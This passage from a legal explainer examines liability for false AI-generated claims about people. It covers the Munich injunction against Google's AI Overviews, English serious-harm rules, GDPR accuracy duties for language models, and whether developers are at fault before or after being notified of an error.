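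Google had to make a credible showing that the seriously damaging factual claims were true. It offered customer complaints from review sites, but the court held that comments by unknown users didn't establish the facts. Google also hadn't shown that it, or its AI, had checked the claims in any way.

The publishers lost on two points, so they had to pay a fifth of the court costs. They hadn't disproved an alleged partnership with a debt collector, and the allegation wasn't damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google. Another sentence they objected to didn't appear in either overview.

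This was an interim injunction, which forbids Google from repeating the statements and carries a fine of up to €250,000 per violation. It did not require proof of fault, but a claim for damages under German law normally would.

The judgment is dated May 28, 2026, and MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* also places it in May. An early Reuters story, Foo's *Google to appeal German court ruling assigning liability*, placed it on "Thursday", which would have been June 11. May 28 was also a Thursday, which may explain the mistake. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) confirms that Google announced its appeal on Friday, June 12. Google told MediaPost that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way AI Overviews works. No decision on the appeal seems to have been published.

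### Serious harm in English law

A claimant in England doesn't usually have to prove that the publisher was at fault, and a publisher that defends a statement as true has to prove that it is. But under section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013, a statement is defamatory only if it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. A company must show serious financial loss.

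Tedone thinks Walters would have struggled to meet this test, because the only reader did not believe the accusation. Chatbot answers also vary from user to user, so it is hard to establish how many people saw a particular claim. It is also unsettled who counts as the publisher of an AI answer.

In Keller's case, the number of users who received the accusation would matter more than the number of copies in the corpus. If 200 people asked about her and 5% got the false answer, about ten people read it. That could be enough if one was an editor about to hire her. English courts generally don't let a publisher reduce its liability by pointing to others who published the same allegation, so the 120 websites would help the developer less than they might in the United States.

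### Accuracy under EU data protection law

People can also use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies whether or not a false claim damages their reputation. Organisations that decide how to use personal data must keep it accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. They must also be able to show that they comply. A person can ask for a correction, and the organisation normally has a month to respond. If it refuses, the person can complain to a regulator, which can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

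Only people have rights under the GDPR, so the Munich court did not apply it to the claimants, which were companies. The court also found that the EU's AI Act would have allowed them only to complain to a supervisory authority.

Correcting a language model is harder to define. In May 2024, a task force of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, reported that users are likely to take ChatGPT's output about people as factual, whether or not it is accurate. The task force said that telling users a chatbot can make things up helps with transparency but doesn't satisfy the duty of accuracy.

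Regulators have differed on whether the duty applies to the model itself. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model's parameters don't store personal data, so people can demand corrections to a chatbot's output but not to the underlying model. The Board was less categorical in December 2024, saying that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators should consider, among other things, how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it.

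Experiments on memorization could therefore become legal evidence. If a model can supply Keller's employer and the wording of the false caption with search off, it is harder to argue that the model contains no information about her. The disagreement also affects which repairs are good enough. On Hamburg's view, reliably stopping the false output might be enough. The privacy group noyb argues that a company can't just hide false information from users while continuing to process it. After ChatGPT falsely described Arve Hjalmar Holmen as a murderer, noyb filed a complaint on his behalf, asking Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model.

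The training corpus is a clearer case because a stored copy of the false caption is ordinary text about an identifiable person. A developer who receives a valid request has little reason to leave that copy in the corpus when training the next model. To find the other 119 copies, the developer would need the kind of near-duplicate search that developers already run for other purposes.

### Fault before or after notice

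Every major developer knows that its models make false statements. The main unresolved dispute in the US cases is whether that knowledge is enough to put a developer at fault, or whether fault begins only when someone reports a particular claim.

The argument for holding companies at fault before anyone reports an error is that the harm is foreseeable. In Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), the lawyers T. Markus Funk and Hope Anderson write that companies owe a duty to prevent foreseeable damage to reputations. They expect some claimants to argue that a chatbot is a defective product because it predictably generates harmful falsehoods. If companies are liable only after they are notified, victims also have to find the errors themselves, and many will never learn about false claims that appear in strangers' chats.

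Even a prompt correction comes after the first readers have seen the false claim. UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, describes an illustrator credited on a newspaper story about a child's murder. Google's AI summaries named the illustrator as the alleged murderer, and Google quickly corrected the error.

The argument against basing liability on a general error rate is that the rate doesn't identify which statements are false. If releasing a model with any known error rate were negligent, every developer would be negligent, however careful it was. The Georgia court rejected Walters's argument that releasing a fallible model is enough to show negligence. The argument for liability is weaker still when the false statement is about a public figure, because actual malice depends on what the company knew about that particular statement.

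Notice gives the company that knowledge. Volokh wrote on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), that if Google's staff knew about the false statements and the company went on publishing them, this might be enough for actual malice, since what matters is Google's state of mind and not the AI's. Quinn Emanuel objects that courts normally judge fault at the time of publication, so a later refusal to correct doesn't change what the company knew earlier. That protects a developer from liability for the first false answer, but it gives less protection for answers produced after notice if each one counts as a new publication.

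Notice also affects negligence, because it makes precautions cheaper. US judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is how much the precaution would reduce the probability of that loss. Suppose searching a corpus for one reported caption and correcting the copies costs $2,000 and lowers the chance of a $100,000 loss by 10 percentage points. The expected saving is $10,000, so the developer should do it. Until someone complains, though, the developer doesn't know whose name to search for. Doing the same for ten million people would cost $20 billion, and most of the searches would find nothing wrong.

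(These figures are invented, and courts rarely calculate so literally.)

But some precautions take little effort even before anyone complains, such as automatically checking an accusation against the page it cites. The Munich court considered this kind of check feasible because Google already has both the overview and the pages it draws on. The court suggested that a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, but didn't have to decide this because the publishers had complained.

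A claimant who hasn't given notice therefore has a much stronger case if she can name a specific, affordable check that the company left out than if she can only point to an error rate. No US ruling in these cases has yet found a developer negligent on either basis.

### Deduplication and source filtering as reasonable care

No court appears to have examined whether a developer should have removed duplicates or filtered its training text by source. The Georgia court credited OpenAI's general efforts to reduce hallucination. In Delaware, Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem, but Adams found no authority requiring Starbuck to do so at that stage. The Munich judgment covers the overview and its sources but not training data.

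Discovery could change this. Bloomberg Government expects courts to demand records of where training data came from, how filters worked and how the company handled complaints. A developer would then have to say which copy of a page its pipeline kept and whether anyone looked for corrections.

Deduplication alone would be a weak defence against negligence claims. Quinn Emanuel suggests that developers may try to defeat such claims by showing that their safeguards match the industry's. Most large developers already remove duplicates for other reasons, so doing the same is little evidence of care for the people named in the text.

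A claimant would have difficulty too, because she would have to show that better deduplication or filtering would probably have prevented the accusation, and no published experiment has measured that effect. Her argument would be simpler if she had sent the developer the agency's correction and the next model, trained months later on the same uncorrected caption, still called her a defendant.
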